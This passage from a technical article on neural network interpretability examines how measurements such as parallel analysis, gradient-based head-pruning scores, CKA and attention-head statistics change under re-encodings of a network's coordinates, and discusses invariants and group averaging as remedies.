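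Chance explains very little of this. As a control, Karasan reran the analysis with one new random seed on the four models that use RMSNorm and 1,200 of their texts. The new seed changed 74 of the counts and none of the decisions, while re-encoding the same models changed 29% of decisions in the median case. Using only one new seed matters little because the gap is so wide. The settings of parallel analysis also made little difference. Across 72 combinations, on a smaller set of cases, the median share of changed counts stayed between 0.86 and 0.99.

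### The spectrum stays fixed and the shuffled reference moves

Suppose every column of $X$ has mean zero, and let $S = X^\top X/n$ be the covariance matrix, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The diagonal entries of $S$ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The spectrum of $S$ consists of its eigenvalues. A rotation $R$ turns $X$ into $XR$ and $S$ into $R^\top S R$, which has the same eigenvalues but usually a different diagonal.

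Shuffling doesn't change a column's variance, so the shuffled covariance matrix has the same diagonal as $S$. Its other entries average to zero across shuffles. Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues of $S$ with a reference built around this diagonal. Almost any rotation changes the diagonal while leaving the eigenvalues the same.

Karasan gives a small example in which the count goes from 0 to 1. The activations vary along a single direction, with variance $\lambda$. In one encoding this direction is the first axis, $(1, 0, 0)$. Only the first column has nonzero entries, and shuffling reorders them without changing their variance, so the largest shuffled variance is always $\lambda$. The real variance is also $\lambda$, so it doesn't exceed the shuffled variance and the count is 0.

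In another encoding the same direction is $(2/3,\ 2/3,\ -1/3)$. Both vectors have length 1 and entries that add up to 1, so a rotation that fixes the all-ones direction can turn one into the other, and even a LayerNorm model allows such a rotation. The variance $\lambda$ is now spread over three columns, as $4\lambda/9$, $4\lambda/9$ and $\lambda/9$. The real columns vary together, so their joint variance is still $\lambda$. Shuffling breaks this link, and the largest shuffled variance drops towards $4\lambda/9$. With at least 40 tokens, Karasan's bound guarantees that the real variance exceeds the shuffled variance at the usual 95% cut-off, so the count is 1.

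Shuffling tests whether coordinates vary together more than they would by chance, and in the first encoding only one coordinate varies. The activations do vary along one direction, but this doesn't make 1 the right answer, because the test depends on the choice of coordinates.

The first half of the example works for any activations. If we rotate them so that the first axis lies along the direction of greatest variance, shuffling cannot reduce the variance of the first column. The largest shuffled variance is therefore never below the largest real one, and the count of significant components is 0. So every text has an encoding in which parallel analysis, in its pure form, finds no significant components in an RMSNorm model.

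The pipeline Karasan tested also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes all the diagonal entries equal and should remove the effect just described. To isolate the effect, Karasan dropped this division and kept the same shuffles for both encodings. Of the 1,200 counts, 1,141 changed although the spectra were identical up to rounding, which confirms the mechanism. The counts changed less often in the full pipeline, and the cause there is less certain, because dividing by the standard deviation also depends on the choice of axes and can alter the spectrum itself.

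### Three requirements that no reference can meet together

One might hope to repair the method with a cleverer reference than column shuffling. Karasan proves that this is impossible for any procedure that works from $X$ alone and returns a reference table $Z$ meeting three requirements:

- each column of $Z$ contains the same values as the matching column of $X$, in some order;
- rotating $X$ to $XR$ turns the reference $Z$ into $ZR$;
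- $Z$ has a different covariance matrix from $X$, since a reference with the same one would have the same spectrum and there would be nothing to compare.

For any direction $v$, there is a rotation $R$ that makes $v$ the first axis. The first column of $XR$ is then $Xv$, the activations' values along $v$. The first requirement means that the reference for $XR$ has the same values in its first column. The second requirement means that this reference is $ZR$, whose first column is $Zv$. So $Z$ and $X$ have the same values along $v$ and, since $v$ was arbitrary, along every direction. A set of points is determined by its values along all directions, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, so the rows of $Z$ must be the rows of $X$ in some order. Reordering rows doesn't change $X^\top X$, so the third requirement fails.

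An analyst has to give up one of the three:

| Reference | Keeps each coordinate's values | Rotates with the data | Changes the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each column separately | yes | no | yes |
| Shuffle whole rows | yes | yes | no |
| Gaussian noise with the same total variance | no | yes | yes |

The first requirement seems like the one to drop, because no single coordinate is special when every rotation is allowed. The theorem also doesn't rule out references that use outside data. It assumes that every rotation is allowed, so it doesn't cover LayerNorm models, although the example with one direction does.

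Karasan also tried two replacement scores built from dot products between tokens' activations, which rotations do not change. Re-encoding changed these scores by less than one part in ten million. The chance that a text with the evidence outscored one without it was 0.697 for one score and 0.712 for the other, about the same as the original method's 0.703. So the original method's dependence on the encoding did not make it more accurate. None of the three did much better than a far simpler measure, the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which scored 0.689.

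### Gradient scores can produce any ranking

The gradient of a weight measures how fast the network's error changes as that weight changes. Engineers sometimes shrink a transformer by adding up the sizes of the gradients in each attention head and removing the heads with the lowest totals. They assume that heads with small gradients are unimportant.

Doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights is a re-encoding that attention allows. A small change in a key weight then affects the query–key products twice as much as before, so the key gradient doubles. By the same reasoning, the query gradient halves. Neither gradient change has anything to do with the head's importance.

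Kim proves that rescaling of this kind can put the heads in any order at all. For one head, let $a$ be the squared size of its key gradient and $b$ the squared size of its query gradient, both greater than zero. Multiply its query weights by a positive number $c$ and divide its key weights by $c$. The head's score $S$, the combined size of the two gradients, becomes

$$S(c)^2 = a c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}.$$

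The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so $S(c)^2 \ge 2\sqrt{ab}$, with equality when $c^2 = \sqrt{b/a}$. The score is continuous in $c$ and grows without limit as $c$ becomes very large or very small, so it takes every value from $\sqrt{2\sqrt{ab}}$ upwards.

Rescaling can put the heads in any ranking without changing the function the network computes. To produce a given ranking, we choose a number $T$ larger than every head's minimum score, then give the lowest head in the ranking a target score of $T+1$, the next $T+2$, and so on. Each head can reach its target with some value of $c$, and rescaling one head doesn't affect the scores of the others.

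For example, suppose the first head has $a = 9$ and $b = 16$, which gives a score of 5, and the second has $a = b = 1$, which gives about 1.4. Setting $c$ to about 6 for the second head raises its score to 6, so it now ranks above the first. Kim carried out the full construction on a trained text classifier and, using factors between 0.16 and 4.5, exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer without changing any predictions.

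### What happened to trained models

The theorem shows which rankings are possible, and Kim's experiments show how far rankings move under rescalings not chosen to produce a particular order. The main set is 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, with scaling factors from 0.125 to 10. In the median test, only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. Two random choices of three heads out of twelve would share 0.75 heads on average, so the agreement was not much better than chance.

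Kim also looked at gradient clipping, which private training methods use to limit the influence of any one training example by shrinking its gradient if it exceeds a threshold. Rescaling changed the clipping decision for 20.8% of examples in the median test. In a separate set of tests, the ranking of examples by gradient size hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998). About 19% of the clipping decisions still changed because all the sizes had shifted relative to a fixed threshold, which a comparison of rankings alone would not have detected.

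The most striking result comes from a version of the language model ELECTRA trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with an accuracy of 95.18%. Kim ranked all its attention heads by gradient and removed the lowest 15% (22 heads), once in the original encoding and once after rescaling queries and keys. Accuracy fell to 50.92%, about chance, in the original encoding, but only to 94.84% after rescaling. Eighteen of the removed heads were the same in both cases, but pruning in the original encoding removed every head in the last layer, while pruning after rescaling left two of them. Since the original encoding gave the bad result, there is no special reason to trust a downloaded model's encoding when ranking heads this way.

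That was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and it required strong rescaling. Milder factors, between 0.5 and 2, still produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points for a model that judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. For a model that classifies film reviews, the same factors changed which heads were removed but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even the mild range is much wider than the slight imbalance that Kim found in public models, so the experiments don't establish that natural imbalance alone changes pruning decisions. However, compression software could easily introduce more imbalance.

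The failure is also limited to scores that use the raw size of gradients with respect to weights, a narrower class than "gradient scores" suggests. Gradients with respect to the network's input depend only on the function it computes, and Kim confirmed that they stayed the same under re-encoding in an image classifier. Some established pruning methods multiply each weight by its own gradient, so the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel.

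### How the remedies did

Kim tried three replacements for the usual score on the 66 tests. The most direct is to switch off each head in turn and measure how much the network's outputs change, which takes an extra run of the network for every head. The second takes less computation and multiplies the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient. The third, called canonical balancing, rescales each pair of matrices to equal size before computing the usual score. Each method picked the same top three heads in both encodings in every test. Balancing also removed the same heads in both encodings in all 14 tests that pruned a whole model.

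These tests used only one factor per head, but plain attention allows any invertible matrix between queries and keys. The effect of switching off a head still doesn't change under this larger group, because the head's output is the same in every encoding. The score that takes less compute, the product of the weight and gradient sizes, does change. For two query weights $(1, 1)$ with gradient $(1, 0)$, it is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. Doubling only the first weight, and halving the matching key weight, gives weights $(2, 1)$ with gradient $(1/2, 0)$, and the score falls to about 1.12. Balancing whole matrices has the same weakness, since it corrects only their overall size.

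For the larger group, Kim derives a fourth score. The network's function depends on the two matrices only through their product, $M = BA$. The score measures the gradient with respect to $M$, counting only changes that preserve its rank, and can be computed from the ordinary gradients with respect to $A$ and $B$. Kim proves that no invertible change of coordinates between the two matrices affects the score. However, it gives one number for the whole product and cannot rank the individual coordinates inside, because they are defined only relative to an encoding.

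### What a pass leaves open

Passing this test does not make a measurement good, since one that always gives the same answer passes every version of it. Karasan's best replacement score is also unaffected by rotation, yet in nearly three pairs out of ten it ranks a text without the evidence above one that has it. In another of Kim's experiments, four rounds of pruning removed 28 heads from a model. Pruning by raw scores removed very different heads in the two encodings and left accuracies of 89.22% and 89.95%. Pruning by balanced scores removed the same heads both times, but accuracy was 88.24%, lower than with raw scores in either encoding.

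Cha and colleagues found that a classifier can do badly even when its input is consistently encoded and contains all the relevant information. They put neural fields that stored handwritten digits into a standard form, then trained a classifier on the hidden activations, outgoing weights and bias. These are enough to compute the stored image by multiplication and addition, but the classifier recognised only 38.7% of the digits. A classifier trained on the result of that computation recognised 81.5%. The two classifiers had different numbers of inputs and parameters, which may account for some of the gap.

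Passing the test shows only that a result doesn't depend on the re-encodings that someone tried. Neural fields with sine functions allow three kinds: reordering units, shifting a unit's bias by a whole period of the sine, and flipping signs. In a version of HiddenProbe that Cha and colleagues trained, reordering changed no answers, but a shift of one period changed 61.6% of them. After they altered HiddenProbe to ignore whole periods, shifts changed no answers, but sign flips still changed 19.1%. They removed that dependence too by altering it further to ignore signs.

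Random sampling within the right group can also miss the worst cases. Karasan's rotations typically moved the component count by 2, but some rotations would reduce it to 0 in the pure form of the method. A random rotation in hundreds of dimensions will almost never align an axis with the leading direction. If the measurement has a formula, it is better to substitute the re-encoding into it and check whether the change cancels, because a cancellation holds for every member of the group. For Asiaee's corrected pruning score, this takes two lines and the change does cancel.

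## Reporting only what no re-encoding changes

The most direct way to make a description independent of the encoding is to report only invariants, the properties that no re-encoding changes. Almost everything of interest is invariant under rotations, but hardly anything is if every smooth change of coordinates counts as a re-encoding.

### Inner products between examples

Suppose an investigator runs $n$ inputs through a network and stores one layer's activations as the rows of a table $X$. The Gram matrix, $G = XX^\top$, contains the dot product of every pair of rows. A rotation $R$ turns $X$ into $XR$, and since $RR^\top$ is the identity,

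$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

For example, suppose two photographs produce activations $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$. Each has a dot product of 25 with itself, and their dot product with each other is 24. A rotation can turn them into $(5, 0)$ and $(4.8, -1.4)$. This changes every neuron's value on both photographs, but the dot products are still 25, 25 and 24.

The Gram matrix also determines the activations up to a rotation (counting reflections). Suppose two tables of the same width, $X$ and $Y$, have the same Gram matrix $G$. For any list of coefficients $c$, the row combinations $c^\top X$ and $c^\top Y$ both have squared length $c^\top G c$. The map that sends each $c^\top X$ to $c^\top Y$ is consistent, because if two combinations coincide in $X$, their difference has length zero in both tables, so they coincide in $Y$ too. The map also preserves every length, so it is a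 rotation on the part of the space that the rows of $X$ span, and it extends to a rotation of the whole space. An investigator can therefore work out from $G$ anything about these activations that rotations don't change.

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose rebuilding transformers around invariants such as $G$. They develop the mathematics but leave experiments for later. $G$ is an unwieldy description of an existing network. It covers only the inputs the investigator chose, and for 1,000 inputs it has 500,500 distinct entries, none of which corresponds to fur or whiskers. Any summary computed from $G$ stays the same under rotations, but someone still has to find an informative one.

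### The query–key product

Inside an attention head, the corresponding invariant is the product of the query and key weights, $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. François and Ravera also list it, but they consider only the case where the same rotation is applied to queries and keys. The product is also unchanged under the larger group that plain attention allows, where $A$ can be any invertible matrix, because $A$ cancels as it does in the scores: $(AW_Q)^\top A^{-\top}W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$.

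The score between a receiving token $x$ and a source token $y$ is $x^\top M y$, where $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, so $M$ contains everything about the queries and keys that affects the scores. When both weight matrices have full rank, as they usually do, it contains nothing else. If two heads have the same $M$, their query weights have the same row space, and so do their key weights. The second head's matrices are therefore $AW_Q$ and $BW_K$ for some invertible $A$ and $B$. The two products are equal only if $A^\top B$ is the identity, so the heads are re-encodings of each other. The same is true of the product $W_O W_V$ of the output and value weights, which determines what a head copies.

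With rotary position encoding, there is a separate product $W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K$ for each distance $\tau$ between tokens. In some models, several query heads share one key head, and Kim notes that a rescaling must then use the same factor for all of those query heads. Each query head still has its own product with the shared keys.

A quantity that these re-encodings leave unchanged can still include something that has no effect on the output. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out that softmax, the step that turns a token's scores into shares of attention, gives the same result when a constant is added to all of them. A key bias $b_K$ adds the same amount, $q^\top b_K$, to every source's score, so it cancels. A statistic computed from the raw scores would still reflect it.

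The query–key product also suggests how to repair measurements that depend on the encoding. The memory-saving method KeyDiff compares stored keys by their cosines, which change when someone re-encodes the head. Yao and colleagues derive a distance that doesn't:

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(q^\top \delta)^2\big] = \delta^\top\, \Omega\, \delta, \qquad \Omega = \mathbb{E}[qq^\top],$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two keys and the average runs over the queries that the head actually produces. This is the mean squared change in score when one key replaces the other. Suppose the keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and $\Omega$ is the identity, so that $d^2 = 2$. Doubling the first coordinate of the keys and halving that of the queries turns the difference between the keys into $(2, -1)$ and the first diagonal entry of $\Omega$ into $1/4$. The ordinary squared distance rises from 2 to 5,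 while $d^2 = 4/4 + 1 = 2$ as before.

### Which quantities survive which changes

Yao and colleagues also considered several common quantities and worked out which of three nested groups of maps (isometries, similarities and affine maps) is the largest that leaves each quantity unchanged. The quantities include canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and reconstruction loss. CCA compares two sets of activations for the same inputs. It finds one direction in each set so that the activations along the two correlate as strongly as possible, repeats this for further pairs of directions, and averages the correlations. CKA compares the Gram matrices of the two sets. Reconstruction loss is used with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a list, and it is the squared distance between the original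 activations and the rewritten ones.

| Quantity | Largest group | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (number of dimensions that centred activations span) | affine maps | which activations are combinations of others |
| Subspace that they span | affine maps | the same |
| CCA | affine maps | linear relations between two sets |
| Cosine between two directions | similarities | angles |
| CKA | similarities | ratios of dot products |
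| Nearest neighbours | similarities | the order of distances |
| Norm of a difference between activations | isometries | a fixed unit of length |
| Reconstruction loss | isometries | a fixed unit of length |

The subspace is equivariant rather than invariant, since it transforms with the encoding, but the number of dimensions that two subspaces share does not change. Reconstruction loss depends on the encoding a little less than the table suggests. A change $A$ turns the error $h - \hat h$ into $A(h - \hat h)$, so a uniform scaling by $s$ multiplies every loss by $s^2$, and the same autoencoder still has the lower loss when two are compared.

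Only the first three rows qualify for the queries and keys of an attention head, because the architecture allows changes to them that alter angles. A method can also easily lose invariance in an early step. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, first discards the directions in which activations vary least. Yao and colleagues point out that an affine map can change which directions those are, so SVCCA as a whole lacks the invariance of its final step.

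### Too few examples to tell representations apart

Always choosing from the top of the table can leave nothing to measure. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, any similarity score that is unaffected by all invertible linear changes gives the same result for every representation of full rank.

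To prove this, let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with $n$ linearly independent rows and $p \ge n$ columns. Add $p - n$ rows to each table to get square invertible matrices $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and set $A = \tilde X^{-1}\tilde Y$. Then $\tilde X A = \tilde Y$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation are $XA = Y$. So an invertible change of coordinates turns either representation into the other, and a score unaffected by such changes can't distinguish them. With 1,000 photographs and a layer of 4,096 neurons, a network that recognises animals and one with random weights would get the same score if both tables have full rank.

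More examples would solve this, but Kornblith and colleagues note that some image networks have layers with more neurons than their training sets have examples. They recommend a score that ignores only rotations and uniform scaling. It isn't possible to add separate scaling for each axis and stop there, because every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a scaling of the axes, followed by another rotation. Their choice is CKA, which for tables with centred columns is

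$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the dot product of the two Gram matrices read as long lists, so CKA is the cosine similarity between them.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one in the same position. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, while two versions of CCA did so 10.6% and 1.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The gap was much smaller in transformers, where all the methods found some of the structure and one version of CCA was among the best.

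CKA succeeds because it uses information about how much the activations vary in each direction, which invariance to the larger group would discard. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this information is meaningful because separately trained networks develop similar directions of large variance, and because gradient descent, the usual training method, is itself sensitive to scale. This similarity is the kind of recurrence across training runs that Yao and colleagues ask for, but it doesn't make CKA an invariant of the network's function. In a ReLU network, multiplying one unit's activations by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the outputs unchanged. That unit would then dominate the Gram matrix, and CKA could change drastically.

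*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a different reason to doubt full linear invariance. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit during training, applies an invertible linear change that alters a network's behaviour, so perhaps a similarity score shouldn't ignore such changes. This is a fair point about changes that the next layer doesn't undo. In a re-encoding, the next layer does undo the change, but a score computed from one layer's activations can't show whether that happened.

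### If any smooth change of coordinates is allowed

The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what an investigator could still report if the permitted changes weren't even linear. Write a network as a chain of states, with $x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i)$. At each layer, allow any smooth invertible function $g_i$ with a smooth inverse, such as a change to polar coordinates in a region where they are well behaved. The layer functions become

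$$f_i' = g_{i+1} \circ f_i \circ g_i^{-1},$$

and the network as a whole computes what it did before.

Wentworth begins with a small region around one point, where the layer is close to linear. Its Jacobian $J$, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, describes it there. Re-encoding turns $J$ into $BJA^{-1}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the Jacobians of the two coordinate changes and can be any invertible matrices. With suitable $A$ and $B$, any $J$ of rank $r$ becomes a matrix with $r$ ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. So two layers of the same size whose Jacobians have the same rank are indistinguishable in this linear approximation.

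The rank is still worth knowing. Wentworth gives the example of a layer that maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers through a summary of only 22, so its Jacobian has rank at most 22 in every encoding. To look for such structure, he suggests computing the Jacobian at many inputs and checking whether its rank is consistently low, at least approximately. However, only the exact rank is invariant. A Jacobian that stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.001 looks nearly rank 1, but a re-encoding can multiply the second output by 1,000, making the two stretches equal.

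Wentworth turns to functions on a finite set to find structure that isn't confined to one small region. Suppose one function from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to itself sends 1, 2 and 3 to one output and 4 and 5 to another, while a second sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one output and 5 to another. Both pass through a summary with two values, but no relabelling turns one into the other, because the level sets (the groups of inputs that share an output) have sizes 3 and 2 in the first function and 4 and 1 in the second.

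Only the sizes of a function's level sets are preserved by every relabelling of its inputs and outputs. If two functions have level sets of the same sizes, we can pair level sets of equal size and then pair their outputs, which gives a relabelling that turns one function into the other. The 3,125 functions from five values to themselves therefore fall into seven types, one for each way of writing 5 as a sum of positive whole numbers. The 16 logic gates with two inputs fall into three types if we may relabel the four input patterns freely. XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, has the same type as a gate that copies its first input, because each has two level sets of size 2.

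In the continuous case, a re-encoding can change even the sizes, because a smooth map can stretch a short interval over the whole number line. Only topological properties are left, those that smooth stretching and bending cannot change. The inputs that a layer sends to zero might form a line, a circle, two circles or a knot, and no re-encoding can turn one of these into another.

A layer is sparse if each of its outputs depends on only a few of its inputs. Re-encoding can change sparsity, so we can't report it. This is a serious loss, because researchers often treat a sparse description as a sign that they have found the right features. Near any point around which a layer's rank $r$ is constant, suitable coordinates make the layer copy $r$ of its inputs and set its other outputs to zero, which is as sparse as it can be while keeping its rank. For a whole network, if every layer before the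 last is invertible, we can label each internal state by the input that produced it. Those layers then copy their inputs unchanged, and the last layer computes the network's whole function. Since some encoding always makes the layers sparse, finding a sparse encoding gives no information about the network.

Wentworth guesses that low-dimensional summaries of this kind account for a bit less than half of what interpretability needs, and that topology adds a small amount. Fixing the labels on a network's real inputs would recover somewhat more information. In the example with five values, we could then report that the function merges 1, 2 and 3, not just that it merges some three values. But we would still have nothing to report for a layer that merges no inputs.

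### Proposals for allowing fewer changes

Wentworth concludes that fewer changes should be permitted, and considers three ways to restrict them. The first could use structure in text and images, such as which pixels are neighbours, that arbitrary changes destroy. He worries that this brings in our knowledge of the data, when the aim is to use only what the network has learned. The second could use coordinates favoured by the training process, though he suspects this would mostly reproduce the third option, which he prefers. The third is to reject encodings that a small change in the weights would disrupt.

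Several people disagreed about where preferred coordinates come from. One commenter argued that they usually come from the architecture, because functions such as ReLU single out the neuron axes, while any preferred axes in the data should disappear after the first layer of weights. Wentworth replied that ReLU singles out axes only if we consider just linear changes of coordinates. Another reply pointed out that layers don't mix everything. An image network that processes small patches can't combine distant ones in a single step, and a transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token.

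A commenter also suggested taking the dot products between neurons' activations, averaged over many inputs, and using the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as axes. Wentworth objected that this works only for rotations. The commenter then proposed rescaling the new axes to equal length and looking at the weights between them, which would handle stretching but perhaps not nonlinear changes. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) develops a related idea, a basis that doesn't depend on certain redundancies among activations and Jacobians.

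The most useful reply came from Furman, who suggested permitting only changes that result in a function a neural network can still compute, at least approximately. The resulting problem is what statisticians call non-identifiability, where different parameter values give the same predictions. Furman reports that the only ways to change a ReLU network's parameters without changing its predictions are to reorder or rescale its units, unless a smaller network could replace it. A randomly chosen network has zero probability of being such an exception. But Furman adds that training may push real networks close to the exceptions, which would help explain why engineers can remove so many of their parts. The theorems don't cover this approximate redundancy. Still, Furman's restriction replaces Wentworth's enormous group with the modest groups that architectures allow, under which many more quantities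 are invariant.

### Whether invariants predict what attention heads do

Karasan's rotation-invariant scores did about as well as the method they replaced, but none of them did very well. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, offers a better test of whether an invariant can be informative. The invariant, $\rho$, measures how strongly a head with rotary encoding can respond to the distance between tokens:

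$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal D} \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top (R(\Delta) - I)\, W_K\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal D$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can handle. The numerator measures how much the query–key product at distance $\Delta$ differs from the product at distance zero. If $\rho = 0$, the head's scores don't vary with distance over $\mathcal D$, whatever the input. A high $\rho$ means only that the head could respond to distance, and it may not do so on a given text.

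Bento compared $\rho$ with a behavioural measure, induction strength. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it, so after "A B … A" it promotes "B". Induction strength measures how strongly a head does this when the model is fed repeated random sequences. Bento predicted that induction heads would have a low $\rho$ because they look for matching content. The results for four models are below, with the rank correlation between $\rho$ and induction strength in the second column.

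| Model | Correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of heads by $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

So $\rho$, which is computed from the weights alone, narrows the search for the strongest induction heads. In TinyLlama, the ten strongest are among the 49 heads with the lowest $\rho$, out of 704. In Mistral-7B, they are among the lowest 300 or so, out of 1,024. Most heads with a low $\rho$ are therefore not among the strongest induction heads, and Bento describes a low $\rho$ as necessary but not sufficient.

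A second experiment is much less convincing. YaRN adjusts the rotary encoding so that a model can read longer texts. Bento applied it to all of Mistral-7B's heads, then only to the half with the highest $\rho$. On short texts, perplexity rose from 7.63 to 19.37 with all heads changed and to 12.92 with half changed. On texts of 4,096 tokens, it rose from 5.44 to 162.96 with all heads changed and to 130.34 with half changed. Changing any half of the heads would probably do less damage than changing them all, and Bento gives no figures for a random half. Both versions were far worse than the unmodified model, although Bento tested only lengths that the model could already handle.

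$\rho$ isn't completely independent of the encoding either. Bento acknowledges that it can change when all of a token's scores shift by the same amount, even though this doesn't change the softmax output, and argues that training discourages large weights that have no effect. The four models have no key biases, which removes one obvious source of such shifts. Multiplying RMSNorm's gains into the query and key weights doesn't affect the model's outputs, but it generally changes both norms in $\rho$, so a comparison between heads should use weights in the same format.

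Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, although they were trying to save memory rather than find invariants. They wanted to identify which heads need a whole text and which need only its opening and the latest few hundred tokens. Their criterion uses the singular values of a head's query–key product, which measure how strongly it responds along each of its main directions. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get proportions $p_k$, then compute the effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while proportions of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2.

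In practice they work with a smaller matrix, $C = (W_Q W_Q^\top)(W_K W_K^\top)$, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. Re-encoding the head turns $C$ into $ACA^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues, so the effective rank doesn't change. The formula leaves out rotary encoding, but a version that includes it ranked the heads very similarly.

Yang and colleagues hid a passkey at various depths in texts of 32,000 tokens and asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to retrieve it, while restricting more and more attention heads to the first 128 tokens and the last 256. Accuracy barely fell when they started with the heads of highest effective rank, collapsed quickly when they started with the lowest, and was in between when they restricted heads in random order. This comparison has the control that Bento's second experiment lacks. On 21 tasks with long texts, restricting the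 half of the heads with the highest effective rank preserved 96.5% of the original performance on average across the models they tested.

Rotating or uniformly scaling the residual stream doesn't change effective rank, but other invertible changes can. No invertible change alters exact rank, but it would have been useless here because it is the same for all heads of a given size whose query–key products have the highest possible rank, as Tran and colleagues expect of heads in practice.

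## Averaging over the equivalent encodings

An investigator can take any measurement that depends on the encoding, compute it in every equivalent encoding, and report the mean. This is more mechanical than finding an informative invariant, which can take some ingenuity. Averaging works for reorderings and rotations, but not for the rescalings and invertible matrices that ReLU units and attention heads allow.

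### The group average as a projection

For a group $G$ with finitely many members, the group average of a measurement $f$ is

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(g\cdot x)$$

where $x$ is an encoding and $|G|$ is the number of re-encodings. If we start from $h\cdot x$ instead, the terms become $f(gh\cdot x)$. As $g$ runs through the group, so does $gh$, so the same terms come up in a different order and the mean stays the same.

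Averaging over a continuous group, such as the rotations, requires an integral instead of a sum, weighted by a probability distribution that no re-encoding changes. Every compact group has exactly one such distribution, its normalised Haar measure. For rotations of a plane, this distribution makes all angles equally likely.

Some results, such as feature directions, are supposed to change with the encoding. Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, give the version of the average for this case, which translates each result back before adding it:

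$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x).$$

If the procedure was already equivariant, all the terms are equal and averaging does nothing. If it wasn't, the averaged procedure is.

When $f$ is invariant, every term in the average equals $f(x)$, so $\bar f = f$. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) notes that a function is invariant exactly when averaging leaves it unchanged. Averaging twice is therefore the same as averaging once, which makes averaging a projection, and its possible results are exactly the invariants. An investigator can't learn anything from an average that they couldn't have learned directly from an invariant, but averaging lets them produce an invariant without having to think of one.

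It also produces a particular invariant. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, studied what models gain from respecting a compact group. A result of theirs, which *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022) verifies, is that $\bar f$ is the invariant function closest to $f$ in mean squared distance, as long as the group doesn't change the distribution of inputs. If the true answer $f^*$ is itself invariant, Pythagoras' theorem gives

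$$\lVert f - f^*\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar f - f^*\rVert^2 + \lVert f - \bar f\rVert^2,$$

so averaging can't increase the squared error.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on trained networks that predict how physical systems evolve. For a simulation of rod-shaped particles in a fluid, they averaged each prediction over the eight rotations and reflections of a square, and the total error over 15 steps fell from 10.81 to 7.01. But averaging makes predictions worse when the transformations aren't symmetries of the problem. Averaging a classifier of particle jets over all rotations in space lowered its accuracy from 82.5% to 80.0%, because the data come from a collider with a fixed beam direction.

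### What averages of (3, 4) retain

Suppose a layer with two units produces the activation $(3, 4)$, and every rotation counts as a re-encoding. The average of the activation over all rotations is $(0, 0)$, because each rotated version cancels with its opposite. Every other activation also averages to $(0, 0)$, so this average is invariant but can't be used to tell activations apart.

The square of the first coordinate is 9 in the original encoding and can be anything from 0 to 25 in the others. The activation has length 5, so after a rotation its first coordinate is $5\cos\theta$ for some angle $\theta$. The average of $\cos^2\theta$ over all angles is one half, so the squared coordinate averages to $25/2 = 12.5$. This is half the squared length, an invariant that we could have reported without averaging. In the same way, the product of the first coordinates of two different activations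 averages to half their dot product, so an investigator could recover the whole Gram matrix from averages. The multiplication has to come before the averaging, because averaging the activations and then multiplying gives zero.

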